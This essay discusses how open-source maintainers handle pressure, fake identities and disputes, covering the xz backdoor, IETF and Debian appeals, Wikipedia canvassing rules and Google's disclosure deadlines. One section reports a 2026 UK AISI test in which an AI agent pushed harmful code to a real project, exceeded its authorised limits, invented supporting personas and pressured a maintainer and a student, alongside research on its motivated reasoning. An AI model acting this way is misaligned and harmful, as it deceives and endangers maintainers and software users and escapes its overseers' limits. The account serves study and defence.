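Other projects may have received similar approaches. *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert*, an April 2024 warning by Ginn and Arasaratnam, describes a series of emails to OpenJS, which hosts JavaScript projects. The emails had similar wording, different names and overlapping addresses. The senders urged OpenJS to update a popular project because of critical vulnerabilities but didn't identify any. They also wanted to become maintainers, although they had done little for the project. OpenJS gave none of them access. It noticed a similar pattern at two projects hosted elsewhere and informed the US government's cybersecurity agency.

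The overlapping addresses are better evidence of false identities than anything Collin had. The evidence for a wider campaign is weaker. The alert does not reproduce the emails or establish what the senders would have done with access, and its wording varies between xz being "likely not an isolated incident" and that it "may not be" one.

The warning signs Ginn and Arasaratnam listed include strangers who pursue a maintainer in a friendly but aggressive way, ask for maintainer status, get endorsements from other strangers, or create a false sense of urgency. Their alert also advised maintainers to notice how an exchange makes them feel, since self-doubt and a sense of not doing enough might be signs of an attack.

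Sincere users can set off almost all of these. Dr. Greg, the kernel contributor who asked about his patches after two months of silence, was persistent. Kim's critics were mostly strangers who supported one another, and they probably made him feel inadequate, but they were right that his code was unsound. A maintainer who took the advice too literally could have dismissed them as attackers. One maintainer went about that far, writing in a post that begins *the lesson I'm choosing to take from xz* that anyone who applied pressure or guilt "should immediately be told no, for security reasons".

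The policy in that post makes sense for requests for control, but much less for bug reports. A sincere stranger who is refused merge rights this month can keep sending patches and ask again in a year, but if the maintainer refuses to read a sincere bug report, users keep the bug. The warning signs are therefore good reasons to delay granting authority, even though many of the people delayed will be honest, but poor reasons to ignore what somebody says about the software.

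### An agent that supported itself

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 case in which the identities were certainly false. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had set AI agents a security exercise on a simulated network. One agent, running Anthropic's Mythos 5, submitted a harmful change to a real open-source project unrelated to the exercise. Without being told to deceive anyone, it then created false identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused.

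Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who was looking for projects to help with, posted a warning about the change on the project's page, according to a Reuters report carried as NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*. The account that had submitted the change insisted that it was harmless, and a second account, posing as an engineer in Germany, agreed. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) recounts that the second account claimed to belong to a user of the software who had reviewed the change separately. The agent also appealed to fairness, writing, "I don't think your warning is fair," as quoted in Constantin's *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (2026).

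Demir told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". So the invented reviewer put pressure on Demir as well as the maintainer, and a less confident critic might have withdrawn the warning. Demir checked the code again and stood by his warning. The maintainer then rejected the change "for security reasons".

Two accounts took the agent's side, and one, Demir's, opposed it. Demir was also a stranger making an urgent claim, so he matched some of the foundations' warning signs. A maintainer who distrusted all unknown newcomers would have had no reason to believe him over the second account. But other people could examine the change, and that settled the matter without anyone having to find out which accounts belonged to real people.

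### How rare the behaviour was

UK AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, it found a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them in one run. Mythos 5 took the other 17 in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent, which matches Anthropic's count as reported by Constantin.

The 21 per cent covers several kinds of behaviour, such as leaving public messages that offered to cooperate with other agents. UK AISI describes only one sustained effort to pressure a maintainer using false identities. If that effort happened in a single run, the rate for Mythos 5 was about 2 per cent. With so few runs, the true rate under the same conditions could be well below 1 per cent or as high as about 12 per cent. This range is calculated as if the runs were independent, but they weren't entirely, because later agents found and reused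 accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

The conditions were also unusual. UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions implied that the agent couldn't finish the task without exceeding its limits. UK AISI found no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing and said it couldn't tell how likely such behaviour would be elsewhere.

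The attack was rare, but much less so once an agent had reached a certain point. Kumari (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic restarted the task from one such point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of the replays, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. These percentages count all replays in which the attack began, some of which may not have included invented supporters.

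In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at UK AISI (2026) tested whether the agent had mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise. During the incident, its reasoning had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", including the real maintainer it was inventing people to persuade. The researchers edited the agent's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, then let it continue in a simulation. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 still attacked in every run they observed, although it usually stated that an attack would harm a real person when they asked it directly. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

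Järviniemi and colleagues think those results support the hypothesis of "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches a false conclusion that makes its plan seem acceptable. A simple mistake doesn't explain the results very well. But the setting was simulated, and a model may act differently if it has worked out that no real people are involved.

### What maintainers can check

The agent was trying to get approval for one piece of code, which the maintainer could inspect, while Tan wanted lasting authority over xz. Checking Tan's early patches wouldn't have helped Collin, because they appear harmless even in hindsight, and checking whether Collin was overworked would only have confirmed what Kumar and Ens said. Tan waited more than two years before planting the back door, whereas the agent's whole effort took 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a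 Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

A maintainer can search a project's archive for a name in about a minute. An empty result proves nothing about one person, but it is more suspicious when several people with no history want the same stranger promoted. Maintainers can also ask for details. OpenJS could have asked which vulnerabilities the senders meant, and Collin could have asked Kumar to test one of the waiting patches and report the results. An impatient but sincere user may be glad to help speed things up. An attacker can test patches too, but has to do separate work for each invented person.

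That extra work may not deter attackers for long. The matplotlib agent used a single, openly artificial identity and wrote long posts faster than a person could. An agent with five identities could presumably give each a plausible record. Ginn and Arasaratnam suggest asking whether anyone has seen a contributor at a meeting or event, which is harder to fake. But this test would also count against people who can't travel and people who prefer a pseudonym, such as Nemo157, who proved that actix-web's flaw was real.

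Maintainers can make invented supporters less useful without identifying them. If a project has a rule against deciding by the number of supporters, a second account adds nothing unless it gives a new reason. Collin could also have agreed that xz's development was slow without accepting that he had to share control that summer. The foundations recommend that a second developer review every change where possible, even a maintainer's own, but Collin had nobody to do that until he promoted Tan.

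## Written rules for taking a dispute further

Lasse Collin had to judge complaints about himself because xz had nobody else to do it. In 2021, Rust had nobody above its core team to hear an appeal. Danilo Krummrich's question to Linus Torvalds was an informal appeal that Torvalds was free to ignore. Other organisations have written rules for taking a dispute further. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, and Debian both have procedures for reviewing a decision. Wikipedia regulates how its editors tell other people about a dispute, and Google's security researchers publish a timetable for disclosing software flaws.

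### The ladder of appeals at the IETF

Anyone can join an IETF working group, and most of the discussion happens on public mailing lists. A chair decides when the group has agreed. The IETF's *Internet Standards Process* (1996), usually known as RFC 2026, lets people challenge that decision even if they don't belong to the group. They must believe that the group failed to consider their views properly or made a technical mistake serious enough to endanger its work.

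Someone who disagrees with a working group in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) starts with the group's chair. If that doesn't settle the dispute, they can go to the area director, who supervises several related groups, then to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), on which all the area directors sit, and finally to the Internet Architecture Board (IAB). The IAB can't issue a decision that only the IESG can make, but it makes the final decision on whether the IETF followed its own procedures. Someone who thinks the procedures themselves are unfair can complain to the trustees of the Internet Society, the non-profit organisation that supports the IETF.

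In a statement on appeals, the IESG (2025) requires people appealing a decision to identify it, give their grounds and state the remedy they want. They must give facts and reasons, and avoid speculation, "characterization of intentions, or personal accusation". Under this rule, the matplotlib agent could have complained that Scott Shambaugh closed its pull request without reviewing the code, but it would have had to leave out its theory that he felt insecure. Hector Martin would also have had to drop the word "saboteur".

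The ban makes real bias harder to report. Suppose a chair ends a discussion after one day because the outcome suits his employer. A participant can appeal against the short discussion, but she can't easily explain why he cut it short without characterising his intentions. The IESG also refuses to process any part of an appeal that contains a legal claim, and refers the sender to the company that handles the IETF's legal affairs.

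The IETF handles appeals in public. The IESG encourages people to copy them to the relevant mailing list, and lists the appeals it accepts on a public page. If it refuses to process one, it has to give the reason publicly, and the sender can appeal against the refusal. Most of the audience therefore already knows the subject and can see whether the officials answered the complaint. The IESG also ignores any conditions a sender sets for how it handles an appeal, so an ultimatum has little effect.

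RFC 2026 gives people two months to appeal after a decision becomes public, but it requires officials to answer only within a "reasonable" time, because its drafters wanted to leave room for agreement. This open-ended deadline is sensible for a standard that may last for decades, but it is little use to somebody whose objection will be moot in six weeks.

An area director who rejects a complaint belongs to the IESG, which hears the next appeal, so colleagues review each other's decisions. If two directors share an area and only one handled the complaint, the other doesn't have to step aside. The IAB offers some protection against this, but a newcomer may give up long before reaching it. She has to know which of several addresses to write to and put the whole case in the text of an email, because the IESG ignores attachments and won't rely on outside links. If she gets the format wrong with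 the IESG, she has at least 14 days after its response to try again.

These rules may soon move to a new document. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), a draft from June, would replace RFC 2026.

### Five objections against a hundred supporters

An appeal would be of limited use if a chair could decide by counting supporters. IETF participants like to quote an old line by the engineer David Clark, "We reject: kings, presidents and voting", which continues with a belief in rough consensus and running code. According to *On Consensus* (Resnick, 2014), a group reaches rough consensus when it has addressed every objection, though it doesn't have to accommodate them all.

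Suppose a hundred people support a new standard for writing times, and five object that it can't distinguish 1:30 before the clocks go back in autumn from 1:30 an hour later. If nobody can answer the objection, the group doesn't have rough consensus, however large the majority. The group might accommodate the objection by adding a marker for the time zone, or it might show that the standard is only for countries that never change their clocks. Either response deals with the objection, so the chair can go ahead even if the five still dislike the result.

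Torvalds treated Christoph Hellwig roughly this way when he overruled him on Rust and explained why. But he did not say how long C developers might have to wait for Rust repairs, so by Resnick's standard the discussion was not yet finished.

Resnick also argues that five people in favour and a hundred against might still be rough consensus. In his example, a small group has worked through the objections to a proposal, and then somebody recruits a crowd of newcomers, such as a company's sales and marketing staff, to oppose it. If the newcomers raise nothing that the group hasn't already answered, the chair can proceed. A chair following this advice would not need to find out whether Dennis Ens was a real person.

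This case is easy because the newcomers are marketing staff. They could instead be engineers who will have to use the standard but never take part in the IETF. Such engineers may bring a new objection, and a chair who is tired of the argument may mistake it for an old one. The number of people objecting can also be evidence. If a hundred engineers say they wouldn't use a standard, that is a good reason to doubt it will succeed, even if they all raise the same objection. The Opal maintainers likewise needed to know how many people would stay away.

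The chair makes the first decision on whether the group has answered an objection, and the chair may have argued for one side. Resnick's document is also only guidance, so someone who thinks a chair has ignored it can challenge that only through the appeals procedure.

### Overruling a Debian developer

Under version 1.9 of Debian's constitution (Debian, 2022), developers control their own work, but a Technical Committee of up to eight developers can overrule them by a three-to-one majority. Developers can also make or reverse any decision within the committee's powers, including one to overrule a colleague, by a two-to-one majority in a general vote.

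| Decision | Who can reverse it | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's technical decision | Technical Committee | 3 to 1 |
| The same decision, or one by the Technical Committee | All developers | 2 to 1 |
| A decision by the project leader or a delegate | All developers | More than half |

On a full committee, six votes against two are enough to overrule a developer, but five against three are not. A developer who belongs to the committee normally can't vote on his own case. According to the Debian *General Resolution* that corrected the mistake, an earlier change had accidentally required a majority of more than three to one, so two members could block the other six.

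The high threshold protects maintainers from being overruled by a committee that merely would have done things differently. They may have had more protection in practice. Debian's *Advice to the TC on overruling maintainers* (2013), a draft for a general vote, described the committee as reluctant to overrule anyone unless all its members were "absolutely convinced" that the maintainer was wrong. If so, one doubtful member could block a decision that would otherwise take three to block. The description may no longer fit, but a written power to overrule matters less if the committee rarely uses it.

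Users who aren't Debian developers can benefit from the procedure. The constitution gives the example of somebody who reports a bug and proposes a solution. The committee may decide that the complaint is justified and that Debian should adopt the solution. It doesn't design solutions, and it normally takes a case only after attempts to reach agreement have failed. A contributor with a refused patch would therefore do best to bring working code and a link to the discussion.

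Even then, the committee can't make the maintainer do the work, because nobody in Debian is obliged to work for the project. But people must not actively work against a proper decision. If the committee accepts the contributor's patch, the maintainer can decline to apply it but must let somebody else do it. Torvalds's ruling on Rust left Hellwig in much the same position.

A general vote is harder to start, because one developer must propose it and, at Debian's size, five more must sponsor it. The quorum is one and a half times the square root of the number of developers, so with 1,000 developers a proposal would also need at least 48 votes in favour. Discussion takes at least two weeks and voting another two, unless the project leader shortens them. No committee member has to propose a resolution, but once one does, the committee can be a little quicker, because voting starts automatically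 after two weeks and lasts at most a week.

Debian publishes how each committee member voted. In a general vote, it keeps each developer's vote secret but lets everyone check the total. Secrecy makes it much harder to put pressure on individual voters, as radicals did in the French assembly of 1789. The eight committee members don't have this protection, but people can hold them to account for their reasons.

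Even experienced developers can be unsure of the route. In an April 2025 exchange on a Debian mailing list (Debian, 2025), one developer criticised another for "threatening" a general vote without trying the Technical Committee. Someone replied that the criticism was unfair because the committee can't overrule delegates, whom the project leader appoints to particular tasks. The next person to write had looked for that rule in the constitution and had trouble finding it.

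The confusion is understandable. The constitution doesn't explicitly address whether the committee can overrule delegates, but it clearly lets the developers as a body do so. The project leader can replace a delegate but can't reverse a decision the delegate has already made. A general vote may therefore have been the only certain route, although it looked like an escalation to someone who thought a milder one existed. A newcomer would have been even less likely to work this out.

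### Wikipedia's four questions

Wikipedia's editors settle many disputes, such as whether to delete an article, by public discussion among whoever joins. This gives the losing side a reason to invite friends. Wikipedia's guideline on canvassing, its word for recruiting people to influence a discussion, doesn't forbid invitations. Editors judge an invitation by how many people the sender told, how neutral the message was, whether the sender picked people likely to agree, and how openly the sender acted.

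The contributor whose date parser a maintainer refused could ask herself the same questions before seeking help. She might post once on the library's developer forum: "I proposed a faster parser, and the reviewer closed it because of the upkeep. Could someone who knows this code say whether the gain is worth it?" Or she might write privately to 40 others whose patches the same maintainer had refused: "This project just threw away a 30 per cent speed-up. If that's how it treats outsiders, a lot of people are going to hear about it."

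| Question | Request for a second opinion | Warning of bad publicity |
|---|---|---|
| How many people? | One forum post | 40 separate messages |
| How neutral? | Includes the maintainer's reason | Omits it and alleges mistreatment |
| Which people? | Anyone who works on the library | People with a grievance against him |
| How openly? | She links to it from the pull request | He doesn't know about it |

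The first version passes all four tests and the second fails them all. Most real messages pass some and fail others. If she sends the neutral request to 300 people, the maintainer may spend his evening answering them. If she sends it only to people who dislike him, their opinions will be no fairer because the wording is polite. Krummrich's message to Torvalds and Greg Kroah-Hartman did well on every test except neutrality, because he argued for his own side. That is a minor fault in an appeal to two people who could read Hellwig's side in the same thread. Martin's post on Mastodon was open but failed the other three tests.

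The questions are weaker at detecting threats. If the contributor puts her warning about publicity in the pull request and addresses it to one senior maintainer, she has openly told one person, who has authority. Only her wording counts against her, though the threat is the whole point of the message. Wikipedia's editors worry mainly about people who distort a discussion by joining it. In an open-source project, newcomers usually have no vote, so the greater danger is that they will make refusal unpleasant, rather than that they will outnumber anyone.

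Other editors enforce the guideline. They can warn the sender and mark the discussion so that later readers know about the invitation, and whoever closes the discussion can give less weight to comments from people who came because of it. Administrators can block a sender who persists. These measures have little effect on private messages that nobody reports.

In a link post, Simon Willison (2008) raised a different objection, that the policy looked designed to discourage subject experts and favour "process gnomes", people who enjoy Wikipedia's procedures. That is a little unfair, because editors may post a neutral notice where people interested in the subject will see it. But an outside expert who never reads such pages won't hear about the discussion unless somebody tells her, and the person with the strongest reason to tell her is usually involved in the dispute. In software, the person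 who knows most about an obscure date format may never have heard of the library. A single open invitation to her would be a good use of a wider audience, even if the contributor expects her to agree.

### A deadline for making a flaw public

The first three sets of rules are mostly meant to keep outside pressure away from a decision. Security researchers often use such pressure deliberately. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws in software from Google and others, reports each flaw privately and says when it will publish the details, whether or not anyone has fixed the flaw by then. The team last revised its timetable in July 2025 (Google Project Zero, 2019).

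Suppose the team reports a flaw in the date-reading library on 1 March. Within about a week, it publishes the library's name, the date of the report and the deadline, which is 90 days after the report, on 30 May. It doesn't yet describe the flaw. If the maintainers release a fix on 10 April, the team gives users another 30 days to install it and publishes the details on 10 May. If the maintainers have no fix by 30 May and can't promise one soon, the team publishes the details that day. If they commit to a fix by 13 June, the team can allow them the 14 extra days, and it publishes the details by 29 June at the latest. When attackers are already using a flaw, the deadline is seven days instead of 90.

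If the maintainers refuse to fix the flaw, the team publishes the details at once, along with its assessment of the refusal, and treats the flaw as an ordinary bug.

The deadline puts pressure on maintainers because the flaw's details will be published if they delay. This pressure is much more limited than that of an angry post, since the maintainers know from the start what will happen and when, and can prevent it by fixing the flaw. It is also weaker when they are right that the flaw is harmless, because publishing the details won't help attackers much, though it may still embarrass the project. By contrast, a crowd that accuses a maintainer of prejudice can do as much harm when the accusation is false as when it is true.

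Google Project Zero reports that Google's researchers gave vendors no deadline for over a decade, and that many fixes took more than six months and some never came. Of 1,927 flaws reported since the 14-day extension became available in February 2015, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days, or about 85 per cent, and another 238 during the extension. The team published the other 60 without a fix. These figures are good, but it is unclear how much of the improvement the deadline caused, because software companies also took security more seriously over those years and the team gives no comparable figures from before.

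The early public notice is newer. Tim Willis announced it as a trial in July 2025 to help companies that build other people's code into their own products. These companies often take a long time to pass on a fix, and may not know that one is coming. Willis (2025) conceded that the notices could bring "unwelcome noise and attention" to vendors that no such companies depend on, but thought the benefit of a simple policy for everyone outweighed the inconvenience to a few.

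In a comment on Schneier's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), a reader, Ian McKellar, argued that Google gains when people lose confidence in a competitor's product. He added that half the flaws then listed under the new policy were in Google's products, and that holding Google to the same standard was critical to Project Zero's credibility.

The team seems to hold Google to it. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed six flaws reported that year that had passed their deadlines unfixed, and five of them were in Google's Android system or its Pixel phones. The team had reported two of the Pixel flaws on 17 March, more than seven months earlier. The list is good evidence that the team is fair, but it gives little reason to think that deadlines work, since Google's own phone developers had evidently put up with the embarrassment.

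Vendors cannot appeal the deadline to anyone outside the team. Google had extended it in only 10 of 2,103 cases. Applying the deadline consistently protects vendors from favouritism and makes the threat credible, but it also gives a small project the same 90 days as Apple.

### FFmpeg and Google

FFmpeg tested that assumption in 2025. It is free software for playing and converting video, and volunteers write almost all of it. YouTube, Netflix and the video player VLC rely on it. In early August, Google announced that Big Sleep, an AI system built by Project Zero and Google DeepMind, had found about 20 flaws in open-source projects, including FFmpeg. Big Sleep's reports followed the same trial policy. According to PiunikaWeb (2025), Google later published notices for flaws it had reported to FFmpeg in August and September, most of them of low or medium severity, and sent no patches with them.

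One flaw was in the code that decodes LucasArts Smush, an old video format. It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"* reports that it affected the first 10 to 20 frames of *Rebel Assault II*, a game from 1995. FFmpeg's developers fixed the flaw quickly, then criticised Google in public. On 17 October the project's social media account posted that FFmpeg took security extremely seriously but that "fixes are written by volunteers". Two weeks later the account used the phrase "CVE slop". A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, and slop is a common insult for worthless AI output.

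The developers had a strong argument about the burden on volunteers. Google earns money from services that use FFmpeg, employs skilled programmers and had a tool that could find flaws faster than volunteers could repair them. Jacobs, in *FFmpeg thanks Google for the bug reporting*, quotes Mark Atwood, who used to work on open source at Amazon and had warned colleagues there that FFmpeg was "not a vendor" and that they had "no leverage" over it. A company that sells software can assign more people to meet a deadline, but volunteers can only give up more of their free time or stop volunteering.

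"Slop" was an unfair word for this report, however, because the flaw was real. The flaw is connected with an old game, but if a program includes the decoder, an attacker may be able to send it a harmful file in that format even if nobody using the program has heard of the game. The number of programs that include the decoder is harder to establish. One reader in a thread on Slashdot (2025) estimated that he had 20 copies of FFmpeg on his computer, each built with settings he didn't know.

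Dan Lorenc of the security company Chainguard defended Google, arguing that publishing information about flaws serves the public even when it burdens maintainers. Attackers can use AI to look for the same flaws and won't report what they find, so users would have been no safer if Google had kept quiet to spare the volunteers.

Both sides can be right about this, because the developers wanted fixes or money to come with the reports and weren't asking Google to hide flaws. Another Slashdot reader thought FFmpeg would have little to complain about if Google sent fixes. Google Project Zero writes that its researchers often suggest a patch, so the request was close to its normal practice. Google had also worked more closely with FFmpeg before. When its engineers began testing the software with damaged files, they contacted the maintainer Michael Niedermayer, who submitted the first fix in January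 2012. They went through several dozen rounds of tests over the next two years, according to Google (2014).

The early notice under the new policy reveals only that a flaw exists, and critics sometimes overstated what the policy did. Jacobs, for example, describes it as requiring researchers to disclose vulnerabilities within a week. Willis had expected the notice to be mere noise for some projects, but FFmpeg was not one of them. A great many products contain FFmpeg, and their makers had good reason to want advance warning. The notice mainly benefited those companies, although volunteers did the work.

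FFmpeg's posts were also an appeal to reputation, aimed at a company with far more power than a lone maintainer. Anyone could check the main complaint by seeing whether the report came with a patch. The appeal doesn't seem to have changed the timetable, since the trial was still running in November 2026.

Reports of flaws kept increasing. Clubic's *Le logiciel invisible derrière YouTube, VLC, Netflix et vos serveurs médias* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, and that version 8.1 then included three fixes. In June the company Depthfirst found another 21 flaws for about $1,000 of computing, or less than $50 each. Clubic also says that the maintainer of libxml2, another widely used library, resigned in late 2025, worn out by this kind of pressure. We can't tell from one resignation how common that is, but finding flaws for less money clearly doesn't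 reduce the work of fixing them.

In October 2026 Google temporarily stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products under its reward programme, because invalid AI-generated submissions had overwhelmed its reviewers (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google did this even though it had paid staff. FFmpeg's volunteers had a similar problem, though the report they complained about was valid. They could also stop reading reports, but Project Zero's 90-day disclosure deadline would still apply.

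A fairer deadline might depend on what the finder contributes. Google could keep 90 days for serious flaws and for companies with paid staff, and give volunteers longer to fix minor flaws reported without a patch. This would complicate the policy, and somebody would have to decide which flaws are minor. It would also give large companies a reason to send patches, as FFmpeg's developers had asked.

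### When a crowd arrives on GitHub

Most small projects on GitHub have no appeals procedure, but GitHub's rules apply to all of them. These forbid bullying and harassment, which GitHub describes as habitual badgering or intimidation of a person or group, but still allow people to criticise a decision, even sharply. Anyone can report a comment or an account, and GitHub can remove the content or suspend the account.

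The rule works best against one person who won't stop. It is much less useful against a pile-on, because someone who writes a single polite comment hasn't badgered anybody. Most of the comments in the Reddit example about Nikolay Kim would not have broken such a rule. GitHub also can't remove posts from Reddit, Mastodon or personal blogs, where most of these crowds gathered.

GitHub's terms give some protection against false identities. A person may have one free account, plus one for running automated software, and a human has to accept responsibility for what the automated account does. The operator of the matplotlib agent was therefore answerable to GitHub for its comments, even if the operator never read them. But GitHub has to find out who is behind an account before it can enforce these rules, and it is hard to tell an account for an invented engineer in Germany from a real engineer's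 account.

Maintainers can act faster themselves. They can delete a comment or hide it, in which case readers can still open it. Hiding is usually better, because Kim's deletion of the actix-web bug report gave his critics another grievance and removed a useful technical discussion. Maintainers can also block an account or lock a thread. They can limit who may comment or open pull requests across the whole repository for a day to six months.

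The mildest limit excludes accounts less than a day old unless their owners have contributed before. At Opal it might have kept out some of the sock puppets that arrived from 4chan. A stricter one admits only people whose code the project has already merged, and the strictest admits only people to whom the maintainers have given access. Maintainers have to choose carefully, since these limits affect every thread in the repository and also block strangers with urgent bug reports.

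Before locking a thread, it helps to leave one clear comment with the reason for the decision and an address where people can send new evidence. Someone other than the maintainer under attack should read that evidence, if the project has anyone else. Otherwise the lock will also shut out people who have found a real mistake. When the Mythos 5 agent pressed a maintainer to accept harmful code, limiting the thread to previous contributors could have silenced both the agent's invented reviewer and Sinan Can Demir, the student whose warning was correct.
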